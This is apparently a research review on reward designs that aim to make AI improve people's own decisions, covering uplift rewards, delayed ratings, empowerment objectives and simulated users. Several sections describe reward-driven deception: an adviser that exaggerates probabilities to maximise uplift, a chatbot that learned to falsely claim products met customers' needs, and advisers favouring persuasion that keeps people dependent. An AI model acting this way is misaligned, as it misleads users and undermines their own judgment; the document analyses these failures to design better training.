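The ratings can't show that people preferred the disempowering part of a conversation, because each rating covered the whole exchange and only some users leave one. Some people may also genuinely want to hand over a decision. But if people can be satisfied and misled at the same time, developers need to know what happened after the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes for users. Rewarding accurate forecasts would avoid the problem for factual questions, since flattery does not improve a Brier score, but it would not measure whether someone's choice was her own.

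### Reasons to keep people deciding

Accuracy is not the only reason to leave a decision to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that people may have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because an AI does not share human values. In those cases, the useful comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it.

Some decisions have no correct answer apart from people's values. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o decided a war crimes case that professional judges had already decided under nearly the same conditions. The experiment varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges, who were more likely to favor a sympathetic defendant. A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that prompting did not make GPT-4o decide as the judges had.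 GPT-4o followed the law about as closely as a group of students whom few people would want as judges. Whether it judged better or worse than the professionals depends on what judges are for, and training on legal accuracy cannot settle that.

Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Sánchez notes that a patient can hold an identified, licensed doctor responsible for a diagnosis, whereas responsibility for an AI's output is spread among developers, hospitals and users. But a doctor who approves hundreds of AI diagnoses a day without examining them is accountable only in name. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping people in the process as a formality. It proposes giving authority to whoever has shown competence, while keeping people accountable for the results.

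People can also catch an AI's mistakes. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that someone who knows an AI is more reliable should replace her own reasons with its answer, because mixing in her own opinion will lower her accuracy on average. He replies that she should treat the answer as one strong reason among others. She should hold back from deferring if

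- the question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors
- an equally reliable person or AI disagrees
- she has information that the AI probably did not consider

A doctor who knows that a patient has secretly stopped taking a medicine has good reason to overrule a diagnosis based on the patient's records. Amin and colleagues' model predicts that a person adds most in this situation.

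However, people can correct errors only if they keep their skills. In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterward. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Users also cannot see some of a system's errors. Hospitals had deployed a model for predicting sepsis that scored only 0.63 in an outside test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its poor performance had gone unnoticed in routine use until a systematic check of many cases revealed it.

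Lange argues for keeping people involved, but accepts that the person should defer to the AI if none of his four conditions applies. In such cases, if the question has a right answer and the AI is reliably better, human control reduces accuracy. In the kidney trial, it led to about 20 missed diagnoses in every 100 cases. Better training will also make Lange's exceptions rarer, as models establish track records in more fields and take more into account.

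People would still have good reasons to choose goals, answer for results and watch for failures, but they can do so without deciding each case. One manager can set the policy for a hundred agents, audit a sample of their work and take responsibility for the rest. Values, accountability and error correction therefore support human authority over AI more strongly than they support choosing judgment-support tools instead of agents.

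## Rewards that score the person's decision instead of the model's answer

Most training rewards score what a model produces, such as a forecast, a plan or a criticism. A developer who wants people to decide better could score their decisions instead. For forecasts, the most direct way is an uplift reward, which measures how much a person's Brier score improves with the model's help:

uplift = Brier score without advice − Brier score with advice

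Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive uplift means the advice helped. Say a manager gives a supplier a 60% chance of delivering on time, reads a model's advice and raises her forecast to 80%. If the delivery arrives on time, the uplift is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If it is late, the uplift is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

This reward fits the recommendation of Amin's team to train AI on what people miss. If the manager already has the best possible forecast, no advice can earn a positive reward on average. The adviser does best by finding out what she doesn't know, and to do that it may have to ask her what she already knows. The reward also doesn't score her goals. Two managers who both expect an 80% chance could reasonably disagree about paying for a second supplier, because a late delivery would hurt one of them more.

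### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose the adviser believes the chance is 85%. The manager starts at 60% and moves two thirds of the way toward whatever the adviser states. Let *p* be the adviser's belief, *h* her first forecast and *f* her final one. The part of the Brier score that reflects only how uncertain the event is cancels out, which leaves

expected uplift = (*h* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²

| Adviser states | Manager ends at | Expected uplift |
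|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 0.040 |
| 85% (honest) | about 77% | 0.056 |
| 97.5% | 85% | 0.0625 |
| 100% | about 87% | 0.062 |

Honest advice leaves the manager below 85%. If the adviser states 97.5% instead, she ends up at exactly 85%, which gives the largest possible uplift. Even claiming certainty scores higher than honest advice. The reward therefore favors accurate final beliefs even when the adviser produces them by exaggerating.

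If the manager moves a share *w* of the way to the adviser's stated probability, the adviser's best statement is *h* + (*p* − *h*)/*w*, or the nearest possible probability if that falls below 0 or above 1. This can also mean understating the chance. If she had started at 90%, the adviser would do best to state 82.5%. An honest statement is best only if she moves all the way or already agrees.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that real people respond to exaggeration in much this way. Their participants sorted paintings by period, recognized cities in photographs, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes from census data. They answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answers. In an early round, they revised them only about half the time.

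The researchers built a model of these reactions and used it to choose how confident the advice should look, without changing which answer it recommended. The adjusted advice was overconfident and stayed away from even odds. In a British test with paintings and cities, people who saw this advice ended up 5.2 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the original confidence levels. The advice was right almost 90% of the time on those tasks, so trusting it more usually helped.

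Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They also assume that people would keep reacting in the same way. If the manager noticed the exaggeration and moved only a third of the way toward the advice, even a claim of certainty would bring her to just 73%. The uplift would be 0.049, which is less than the uplift from honest advice when she still trusted the adviser.

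One remedy is to score the stated probability too:

reward = uplift − *k* × Brier score of the stated probability

With *k* = 1, the adviser's best statement falls from 97.5% to 88.8%, and with *k* = 10 it falls to 85.5%. It never reaches 85%, because the penalty for a very small exaggeration is smaller than the gain from moving the manager slightly closer to the adviser's belief.

A developer could instead split the task, using the Brier score alone to train the probability and the uplift reward to train only the explanation. The adviser might then exaggerate in the explanation, for example by calling an 85% chance "almost certain", so the developer would also have to check that the explanation matched the number. Showing the manager the adviser's record might also help her judge how far to move her own estimate.

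### Scoring what a reader comes to believe

The closest working version of this reward dates from 2024. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a small Llama 2 model to write paragraphs that lead readers to accurate forecasts. They turned trivia questions into open requests for a paragraph on the topic. A second model read the paragraph and gave probabilities to the possible answers. The writer's reward was

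reward = log(probability that the reader gave the correct answer)

With natural logarithms, the writer's reward is −0.11 if the reader assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, and −4.6 if the reader assigns it 1%. A paragraph that convinces its reader of a wrong answer therefore receives a large penalty.

The trained model learned to state its confidence, for example by giving a 75% chance that an engineer had been a chief designer for certain racing teams. Readers' confidence then matched their accuracy much better than with a model trained only to get facts right, and their answers were about as accurate or more accurate. This was also true of human readers, although only a model had read the paragraphs during training. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions.

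However, Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew. A reader with no prior opinion can adopt the stated probabilities, so the writer gains nothing by exaggerating. The reward also doesn't compare the reader's forecast with an earlier one, so the writer doesn't learn to find what a particular reader is missing. A full uplift reward would need to let readers use their own knowledge, which would again give the writer an incentive to exaggerate.

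### Ratings after the consequences

Many decisions don't involve a probability that can be scored, so developers have usually asked people whether they liked the advice. But Sharma's team found that people can rate a conversation highly after coming to believe something false. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking for the rating later would work better.

Liang's chatbot helps a customer choose among three products and can see features that the customer can't. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution. In the usual form of training, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In Liang's method, the customer rates it only after a model simulates what happens after the choice and reveals whether the television has 8K resolution. Language models played the customers during training.

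The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. They scored each choice as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8.

| Result with real people | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
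|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. One chatbot, trained on immediate ratings, had learned to claim falsely that products met the customer's requirement. A customer's first rating depends on her expectations, which a chatbot can inflate, but the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation protects against this inflation even when it contains errors, because the chatbot can't influence those errors.

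Later ratings discourage false or exaggerated claims only when they lead to bad purchases. A chatbot could overpraise the best television and still satisfy the customer. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how someone will feel about a new career. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for decisions with many stages.

Real outcomes would be better still, but Band and colleagues point out that a developer would have to trace what a user learned from a model through to a later decision and turn the result into a reward for the model. Suppose a manager hires someone on a model's recommendation, and the new employee leaves after two years. By then the developer has probably replaced the model. The manager's behavior, the salary and a rival's offer may all have mattered more than the advice, and the manager may have asked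 other people too. To learn much about the advice, a developer would need thousands of such cases, preferably with some managers chosen at random to decide without the model.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

Rating each reply separately also discourages a model from asking questions, because a question gives the person nothing she can use yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded replies for what they led to later in the conversation. After a possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The value of the reply is the average, over several continuations, of

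task success + interactivity − penalty for length

GPT-4o-mini played the user and received a hidden goal, such as producing an article similar to a real one. The system compared the finished article with the original, and another model rated how well the assistant engaged the user. The system also penalized text that the user had to read or write.

After training, the assistant, a small Llama model, succeeded on 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems with the simulated user, compared with 12.5% when the same model was only instructed to ask questions. Its interactivity rating for writing documents rose from 62 to 92 out of 100. Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write documents with different assistants. People using the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner.

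These are real benefits, but they concern how well a person carries out her plan. Someone who wants to resign might get a better letter after two good questions about its tone, but the reward doesn't depend on whether she should resign.

A reward for the finished document also doesn't depend on who did the thinking. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 486 people developed ideas with a language model. In one version, the model rewrote their ideas. In two others, it offered suggestions or questions and people did the rewriting. The model's rewriting improved the ideas substantially but made them less varied and left people feeling less ownership of them. Suggestions and questions also improved the ideas, without those drawbacks, and a second experiment with 640 people supported the findings. A developer who rewarded only the quality of the result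 might never notice the loss of variety and ownership.

Bowden (2026) reports in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* that former Anthropic, xAI and Google researchers founded Humans& to strengthen people's contribution at work rather than replace it. The company plans to train models over long interactions with several participants, so that the models ask questions and remember what they learn about users.

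In September 2026 it released Persimmon, which simulates human group chats, according to *Humans And*, a company profile on the jobs website Simplify. The profile lists a coherence score over 80 turns of 60.7% for Persimmon and 98.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Simulated groups might eventually help train assistants for teams, but simulation alone doesn't improve anyone's decisions.

### Leaving the choices to the person

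A developer can also train the assistant to leave decisions to the person, without scoring them. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried this with an assistant that suggests code as a person types. They started from the idea of empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens later. A programmer typing a predictable line isn't making much of a choice, so the assistant can empower her by typing that line for her and stopping when she has something to decide.

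To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut many programs, each at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of each upcoming word or symbol, and the assistant learned to produce the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 80% and the next four symbols have probabilities of 95%, 97%, 90% and 40%. The combined probability is 83% after three symbols and 33% after four, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

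Nobody had to rate suggestions or guess what the programmer wanted. In simulated tests with a cutoff of about 80%, a small Llama assistant and its partner succeeded more than twice as often with this method as with the strongest alternative. The partner was another language model, Gemma, which had also written the programs used for training.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, using a much looser cutoff of about 6%. They compared their assistant with an untrained version that kept its suggestions short.

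| In the study with people | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted and assumed less. These figures don't show that they wrote better programs or made better choices, because the method protects a person's choices but doesn't give them information to help them choose.

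It may also leave people fewer decisions as models improve. The assistant leaves a decision to the person because a model can't predict it, so once a model can predict which candidate a manager will hire, the same rule would let an agent make the offer. Ellis and colleagues expect that in some uses an assistant will take predictable actions automatically. A developer who wanted to reserve hiring for people would have to add a separate rule.

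Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize measures of empowerment that depend only on how actions affect outcomes, because these measures ignore whether people can reach their goals. Their alternative starts from many goals a person might have and gives each one a value *C* between 0 and 1, which is roughly her chance of reaching it, reduced for delay. With the setting they prefer, her power is

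power = log₂(sum of *C*² over all the goals)

A person who can reach any one of four goals for certain has a power of log₂ 4 = 2. If she has only a 50% chance with each, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0. The measure accounts for what people know and the mistakes they make, so explaining how to reach a goal can increase someone's power even if she could always have reached it in principle. When Heitzig and Potham combine the power of many people, they give extra weight to those who have the least.

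Good advice therefore earns a reward under this proposal, and the AI doesn't have to guess which goal someone has. Heitzig and Potham argue that such an AI would tend to communicate well, follow instructions and accept correction. They have proved results about the formulas but have not yet tested the approach in practice. The approach also requires a model of how people behave, a weakness it shares with almost every method discussed here.

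### Simulated people are poor stand-ins

Developers use simulated people partly because reinforcement learning can require comparing several attempts at the same question. DeepSeek's method, for example, compares 16. A person who has read one piece of advice can't forget it before reading the next, so a developer would need 16 similar people for every question, or one simulated person who can start over each time.

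Training on people's decisions could also be expensive. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an adviser on 200 examples could require 32,000 responses from the model it advises. If people gave those responses instead, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 5,300 hours and cost roughly $107,000 at $20 an hour.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant in conversations of up to five rounds, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model after training on real people's messages to AI assistants. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

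The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned steadily higher rewards, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write clear, orderly messages, whereas people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

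Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped somewhat but did not solve the problem, and using a larger model did not help. A larger simulator based on real messages did help. When it grew from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one rose from 68% to 75% on a set of real requests, with other models as judges.

Wu's assistant also learned from a role-playing model, and it helped real people write documents, so such training can be useful. Its simulated users had a specific document to produce, and that task may be easier to imitate than open conversation. Neither result shows that a simulator can predict how reading advice will change someone's mind, which an uplift reward would require.

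Suh's experiment also offers some of the best evidence that a reward can favor people. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages improved most at creative writing, role-playing and editing. It was not detectably better at mathematics or coding than the assistant trained on the role-playing model. Training apparently improved how it worked with a person much more than how well it solved problems. The experiment did not include long agent tasks, so it can't show that agents would gain nothing.

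### When a model takes the person's place

An uplift reward needs a person or a model to answer a question, receive advice and answer again. For their tax problems, Asawa and colleagues used a language model, which attempted each problem, received the adviser's comments and revised its answer. Training on the revised answers produced an adviser that helps other models, including agents.

The cheapest way to train an adviser for people is therefore almost the same as a way to train one for agents. A laboratory could start with real people, replace them with a role-playing model to save money, and unintentionally end up with an adviser that mostly helps models. During training, language models played the reader in Band's work, the customer in Liang's and the user in Wu's, although each team then tested the results on people.

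Substituting models for people matters more when the two audiences differ more. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with a simulator based on real messages. The assistant trained with that simulator still worked well with role-playing models it had not trained with. Training on realistic human behavior may therefore also help an assistant work with models, while training with models may do little to help it work with people.

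If this pattern also holds for advice, agents would still benefit from human data, but people would get a larger share of the benefits. The models in Suh's experiment were imitating people and had no task of their own, so an agent might respond differently.

A developer can make the reward favor skills for helping people by training on decisions where people's limits matter. A manager may have time for only one page, overlook the same risk every year, or know something about a supplier that she has never written down. An adviser that learns to deal with these limits gains skills that an agent needs less. But if the developer rewards only the final answer, the adviser may just learn to be right, which is also useful to agents.

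### Persuasion may pay better than explanation

An adviser can raise a person's score by helping her understand the question or by getting her to adopt its answer. An uplift reward for a single decision doesn't distinguish between the two, and if the adviser is usually right, persuasion may bring a higher reward.

Suppose the manager faces a similar question a month later, and the chance is again 85%. One adviser persuades her to adopt its forecast each time, and she learns nothing. Another explains its reasons, and she moves only two thirds of the way to its forecast, but she remembers enough to start at 70% the next time.

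| | Adviser that persuades | Adviser that explains |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on the first question | 0.0625 | 0.056 |
| Her own forecast on the second question | 60% | 70% |
| Her forecast after advice | 85% | 80% |
| Uplift on the second question | 0.0625 | 0.020 |
| Total uplift | 0.125 | 0.076 |

The explanation made her better at forecasting by herself, which left less room for uplift later. Uplift also rises when someone's unaided forecasts get worse, so over time the reward could favor an adviser that keeps people dependent. Merely expecting help may also make unaided answers worse, which could explain the doctors' weaker first answers in the kidney trial. A reward based on those answers would have overstated how much the AI helped.

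A persuasive adviser also does more harm when it is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the adviser forecasts 85%. A manager who adopts that forecast raises her expected Brier score 0.12 above the minimum. If she moves only two thirds of the way to it, the increase is 0.07, and if she ignores the advice, it is 0.01. Her own judgment limits the damage, but less so if the adviser has learned to overcome her doubts.

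To reward explanation, a developer could ask the manager a related question later, without the adviser, and add her improvement to the reward. Her improvement should be measured against her performance before she began using the adviser, or against that of similar people who never used it, so that the adviser isn't rewarded for making her dependent. These follow-up questions would make training slower and more expensive, and a simulated person would have to learn and forget as people do.

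Developers could also reward particular behaviors. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models for six behaviors that support people's control over their own lives, such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. When a student asks for guidance without the solution, for example, a model that gives the solution anyway loses seven of its ten points.

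Support was low to moderate overall, and a model could do well on one habit and badly on another. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at respecting a user's unusual values.

Sturgeon and colleagues advise against maximizing these scores, which is what training a model on them would do. An experienced user may want an immediate answer, but a model rewarded for asking clarifying questions might ask her one every time. Scoring her decision instead would avoid that, because a needless question doesn't improve it.

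## How to tell whether a change to training signals helps people more than agents

A laboratory that pays for a judgment reward needs some way to find out whether people got more from it than agents did. Most of the disagreement comes down to four conditions that the reward might meet:

1. People's decisions with the model's help improve more than the model's own performance on agent tasks.
2. The gain survives the next generation of general models.
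3. The gain disappears when a model takes the person's place.
4. Industry would not have paid for the work anyway.

The condition that people gain more restates the question. The advantage must also depend on having a person involved, because developers can connect an adviser to an agent with a few lines of code. If the advantage remains when an agent replaces the person, it will soon reach agents too. The conditions about lasting and money come from Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought, which advises funders to avoid problems that more computing power will solve by default or that companies already have strong reasons to solve.

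A reward could fail some of these tests and still be worth having. For example, it might help people for only two years, but those years could be very important.

### Measuring what people gain

Most AI tests leave people out. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. They expect such tests to steer developers toward augmentation and to show directly whether people find a model helpful and understandable. Their evaluations are still in preparation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI centaur benchmarks* page.

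*CentaurEval* (2025) already compares people alone, AI alone, and the two together on programming tasks. The best performers worked out their approach with the AI instead of just having it write the code.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest starting with real problems from open-source software. One group of programmers would work alone, another would work with an AI in real time, and a third would work with an AI but not at the same time. The AI would also try the problems by itself. Researchers would count the problems solved, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or reject a suggestion. They would also test the programmers without help before and after, to see whether the programmers had learned anything.

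The AI-only group is essential because someone who copies every answer from a better model will score higher, but her employer could get that score without her. Conversely, Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier study in which making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

Comparing people's gains with agents' gains raises a problem of units, since decisions might be scored in Brier points and agents' work in tasks completed. One way around this is to train another copy of the model on coding, with the same computing power, and use it as a yardstick. The figures here are invented:

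| Training | Fall in people's Brier score with the model's help | Rise in agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.010 | 12 points |
| Forecasting | 0.020 | 6 points |

Forecasting training helps people twice as much as coding training does and helps agents half as much, so it shifts the balance toward people. This comparison uses the earlier condition *t*/*a* > *T*/*A*, rearranged as *t*/*T* > *a*/*A* so that the units cancel.

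It doesn't prove that people gained more outright. To compare the two gains, researchers could convert each into months of ordinary progress. If new models usually lower people's assisted Brier scores by 0.002 a month and raise agents' completion rate by 2 points a month, then a 0.02 drop in Brier scores from forecasting training would equal ten months of progress for people, and a 6-point rise in completion rate would equal three months for agents.

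How many people would this take? Suppose the Brier scores of single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two groups. Each group must then make about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.02² ≈ 1,570 forecasts

For comparison, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the contest, asked 500 members of the public to answer 20 questions each. That would be enough for six groups, but a real study would need more because errors tend to be correlated across forecasts by the same person or about the same event.

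Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated people only for quick early checks. They also warn that people vary in how well they work with AI, so researchers should measure this skill first.

### Checking a score against general capability

A cheaper check needs no people at all. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether tests of AI safety measured anything beyond general ability. Their method has three steps:

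1. Collect many models' scores on a range of ability tests, and rescale each test to have the same average and spread. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests and 26 chat models.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score. In this case it accounted for 71% of the variation in the results.
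3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

If a skill closely follows general capability, ordinary progress will probably improve it, and rewarding it directly would mostly make that improvement come sooner. The method can't show whether training that skill would also make a model a better agent, because the models in the sample differ in size, data and much else.

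Whether a change to calibration training appears to help people more than agents depends on how calibration is measured. Ren and colleagues compared language models' calibration with their accuracy on the same set of academic questions. The correlation was 95.5% when they used the Brier score but only 20.1% when they used calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The correlations differ because the Brier score also counts the uncertainty that remains when a model is perfectly calibrated, and more accurate models have less of it.

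A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.10. So when a developer compares two models, the one with the better Brier score may just be right more often.

Calibration error is a better sign of whether a reward such as OpenForecaster's has added something that general progress would not. Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, which had not been through chat training.

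Forecasting accuracy follows general capability more closely. Among 2024 models, Karger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting accuracy and scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.67.

Newer figures are similar. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 across 23 models between ForecastBench results and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports the same median correlation between benchmarks from different categories. Forecasting is therefore about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary benchmark is, which leaves some room for a reward to affect forecasting separately from general ability.

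Forecasting results depend on whether the model can see market prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that GPT-4.5 largely copied the prices when it could see them, with a correlation of 0.994. Without prices or special tuning, the best general models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions. At that rate, a training reward that improved forecasts by 0.018 points would put a model six months ahead.

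Researchers could apply the same method to assisted decisions by measuring how well people decide with help from each of 20 or 30 models. A low correlation between people's performance and the models' capability would mean that helping people requires something beyond general progress. This would be the most useful correlation to have and the most expensive to measure.

### Swapping out the person and predicting the market

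Researchers can test whether a gain depends on having a person by giving the same advice to a copy of the base model without the special training. Suppose a trained adviser lowers people's Brier scores by 0.030 more than an untrained adviser does, but lowers the copy's scores by only 0.006 more. The copy gets one fifth of the gain that people get, so most of the gain depends on having a person there.

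The stand-in should be an ordinary model, not one playing a person, because the purpose is to find out what an agent could use. It should also get any background notes the person had, or the advice may fail only because the stand-in didn't know the situation.

Nobody can observe what companies would have done without outside money, but existing products give some indication. A funder with more good proposals than it can fund could also choose among them at random and check two years later how many of the rejected ones companies had built anyway.

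### Five proposals

Finnveden's essay and Forethought's 2026 essay on automated research contain most of the concrete suggestions for improving AI judgment. Nobody has run all four tests on any of those suggestions, so these verdicts are estimates from indirect evidence.

| Proposal | Do people gain more? | Does the gain last? | Does it need a person? | Does it need outside money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
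| Automatically generated forecasting questions | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | No |
| Models trained only on text before a given date | Uncertain | Probably | No | Probably |
| Conditional and causal forecasts | Doubtful | Uncertain | No | Partly |
| Records of expert deliberation | Depends on the experts | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the experts |
| Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | Probably | Probably | Mostly | Partly |

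Finnveden imagines an automated system in which some models write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others answer them, and others check the answers against the paper the next day. He likes the idea partly because of the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. The system can produce more questions as computing gets cheaper.

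Several teams, including OpenForecaster's, have since built such systems, which weakens the case for paying for more. Google DeepMind, xAI and various start-ups already compete at forecasting, and Forethought thinks investors are probably interested in it. A trading program can also use a probability as easily as an analyst can. Developers can use the question sets to train each new generation of models, but general models keep improving at forecasting too.

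Researchers could train a model only on text written by the end of 2015, have it forecast the following ten years, and score its forecasts today. Finnveden suggests leaving out the last 3, 30, or possibly 300 years of text. This would let researchers find out which kinds of reasoning work for long-range questions, whose outcomes take too long to wait for.

The hard part is dating the text. Someone may have edited a 2015 article in 2020, and a single sentence can reveal an election result. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims that AI has beaten top forecasters on past questions, partly because many of the researchers involved admit to leaks of this kind. A model trained without text from the last century would also need a lot of artificial text, and the models generating it would have been trained on information about that century, which could leak into what they write.

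Finnveden proposes training a model on text in date order, so that copies saved during training would each have a different knowledge cutoff. But a developer would have to commit to this order before an expensive training run, without knowing whether it would harm the model's abilities.

Better general models don't remove the need for this work, because they know more about past events and so are harder to test on them. Few customers want an assistant that knows nothing about the last three years, so companies have less reason to fund the work, although trading firms might want such a model for testing strategies. The main weakness of this work as a way to help people more than agents is that developers can use what researchers learn about good reasoning to build agents as well as advisers.

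A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the opposition wins an election. Alexander points out that voters usually want to know instead whether the opposition would cause a recession.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose the economy is weak in half of all election years. In weak years the opposition wins 80% of the time, and the economy is still weak a year later 70% of the time. In strong years those figures are 40% and 20%. Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy. The economy will still be weak a year after about 53% of opposition victories and about 33% of government victories, because weak economies help the opposition win.

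A forecaster can find the causal answer by comparing weak years only with weak years and strong years only with strong years. The difference then disappears. With ten background factors instead of one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Alexander thinks asking people for that many forecasts would be crazy, but an AI could make them for a little extra money.

Models have been weak at this kind of question. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of every combination of two events. A forecaster needs these probabilities to make a conditional forecast. The best model in 2024 scored 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters (lower is better), even though the researchers calculated the superforecasters' score as if the events were unrelated. The experts Alexander spoke to expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get smarter.

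Checking a causal forecast is hard because history happens only once. Lee and colleagues therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how much gold a civilization will have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and play on.

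One trial switched a civilization's government to a republic, and the other gave a civilization 500 gold. Telling the nine models about the change brought each model's forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Claude Opus 4.5 also received questions with an empty condition, and its Brier score hardly changed (0.165, compared with 0.169 for no condition). With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360. The model evidently reacted to the change and not just to the word "if". But a higher Brier score is worse, so this check doesn't show that it reacted well. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations.

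General progress may not fix every weakness. In the longest forecasts from the same game, about half of the treasuries ended up below a level that models had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) analyzes these questions and argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. If so, a reward for anticipating disasters could stay useful longer than one for ordinary forecasts.

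Freeciv may be less suitable for measuring how much AI helps people. Ten people tried 24 of the questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

A minister choosing between policies needs causal forecasts, and so does an agent choosing between actions. A model that can predict the result of each possible step has much of what planning requires, so training models to make causal forecasts could easily help agents more than it helps people. Start-ups already sell conditional forecasts, but the Freeciv experiments came from a research institute, and companies have less reason to fund careful tests of cause and effect.

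Forethought wants records of researchers' discussions and of wise decisions, which would take time to collect however capable models become. Finnveden's advice to rely on computing power instead of human knowledge seems to be a reason not to collect them. But they could still be valuable if developers used them to check a model's reasoning and not just to make it imitate experts.

In a small example, Karger and colleagues asked 39 superforecasters to make forecasts alone and then, about halfway through a nine-day study, let them see one another's reasons and discuss the questions. The published data include forecasts, reasons, search terms and useful web pages, and the researchers hope others will train models on the data.

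Who benefits depends on whose discussions developers record. Forethought gives automating research as a reason to record researchers. If those researchers work on AI, the records could help agents take over choosing research directions. AI companies can also record their own staff without outside money, while nobody has a similar incentive to record how a health ministry weighs a vaccine's risks. Even the ministry's records could train an agent to replace the officials, unless they also showed what each official believed beforehand and what changed her mind. An AI adviser could use those details to learn what people tend to miss.

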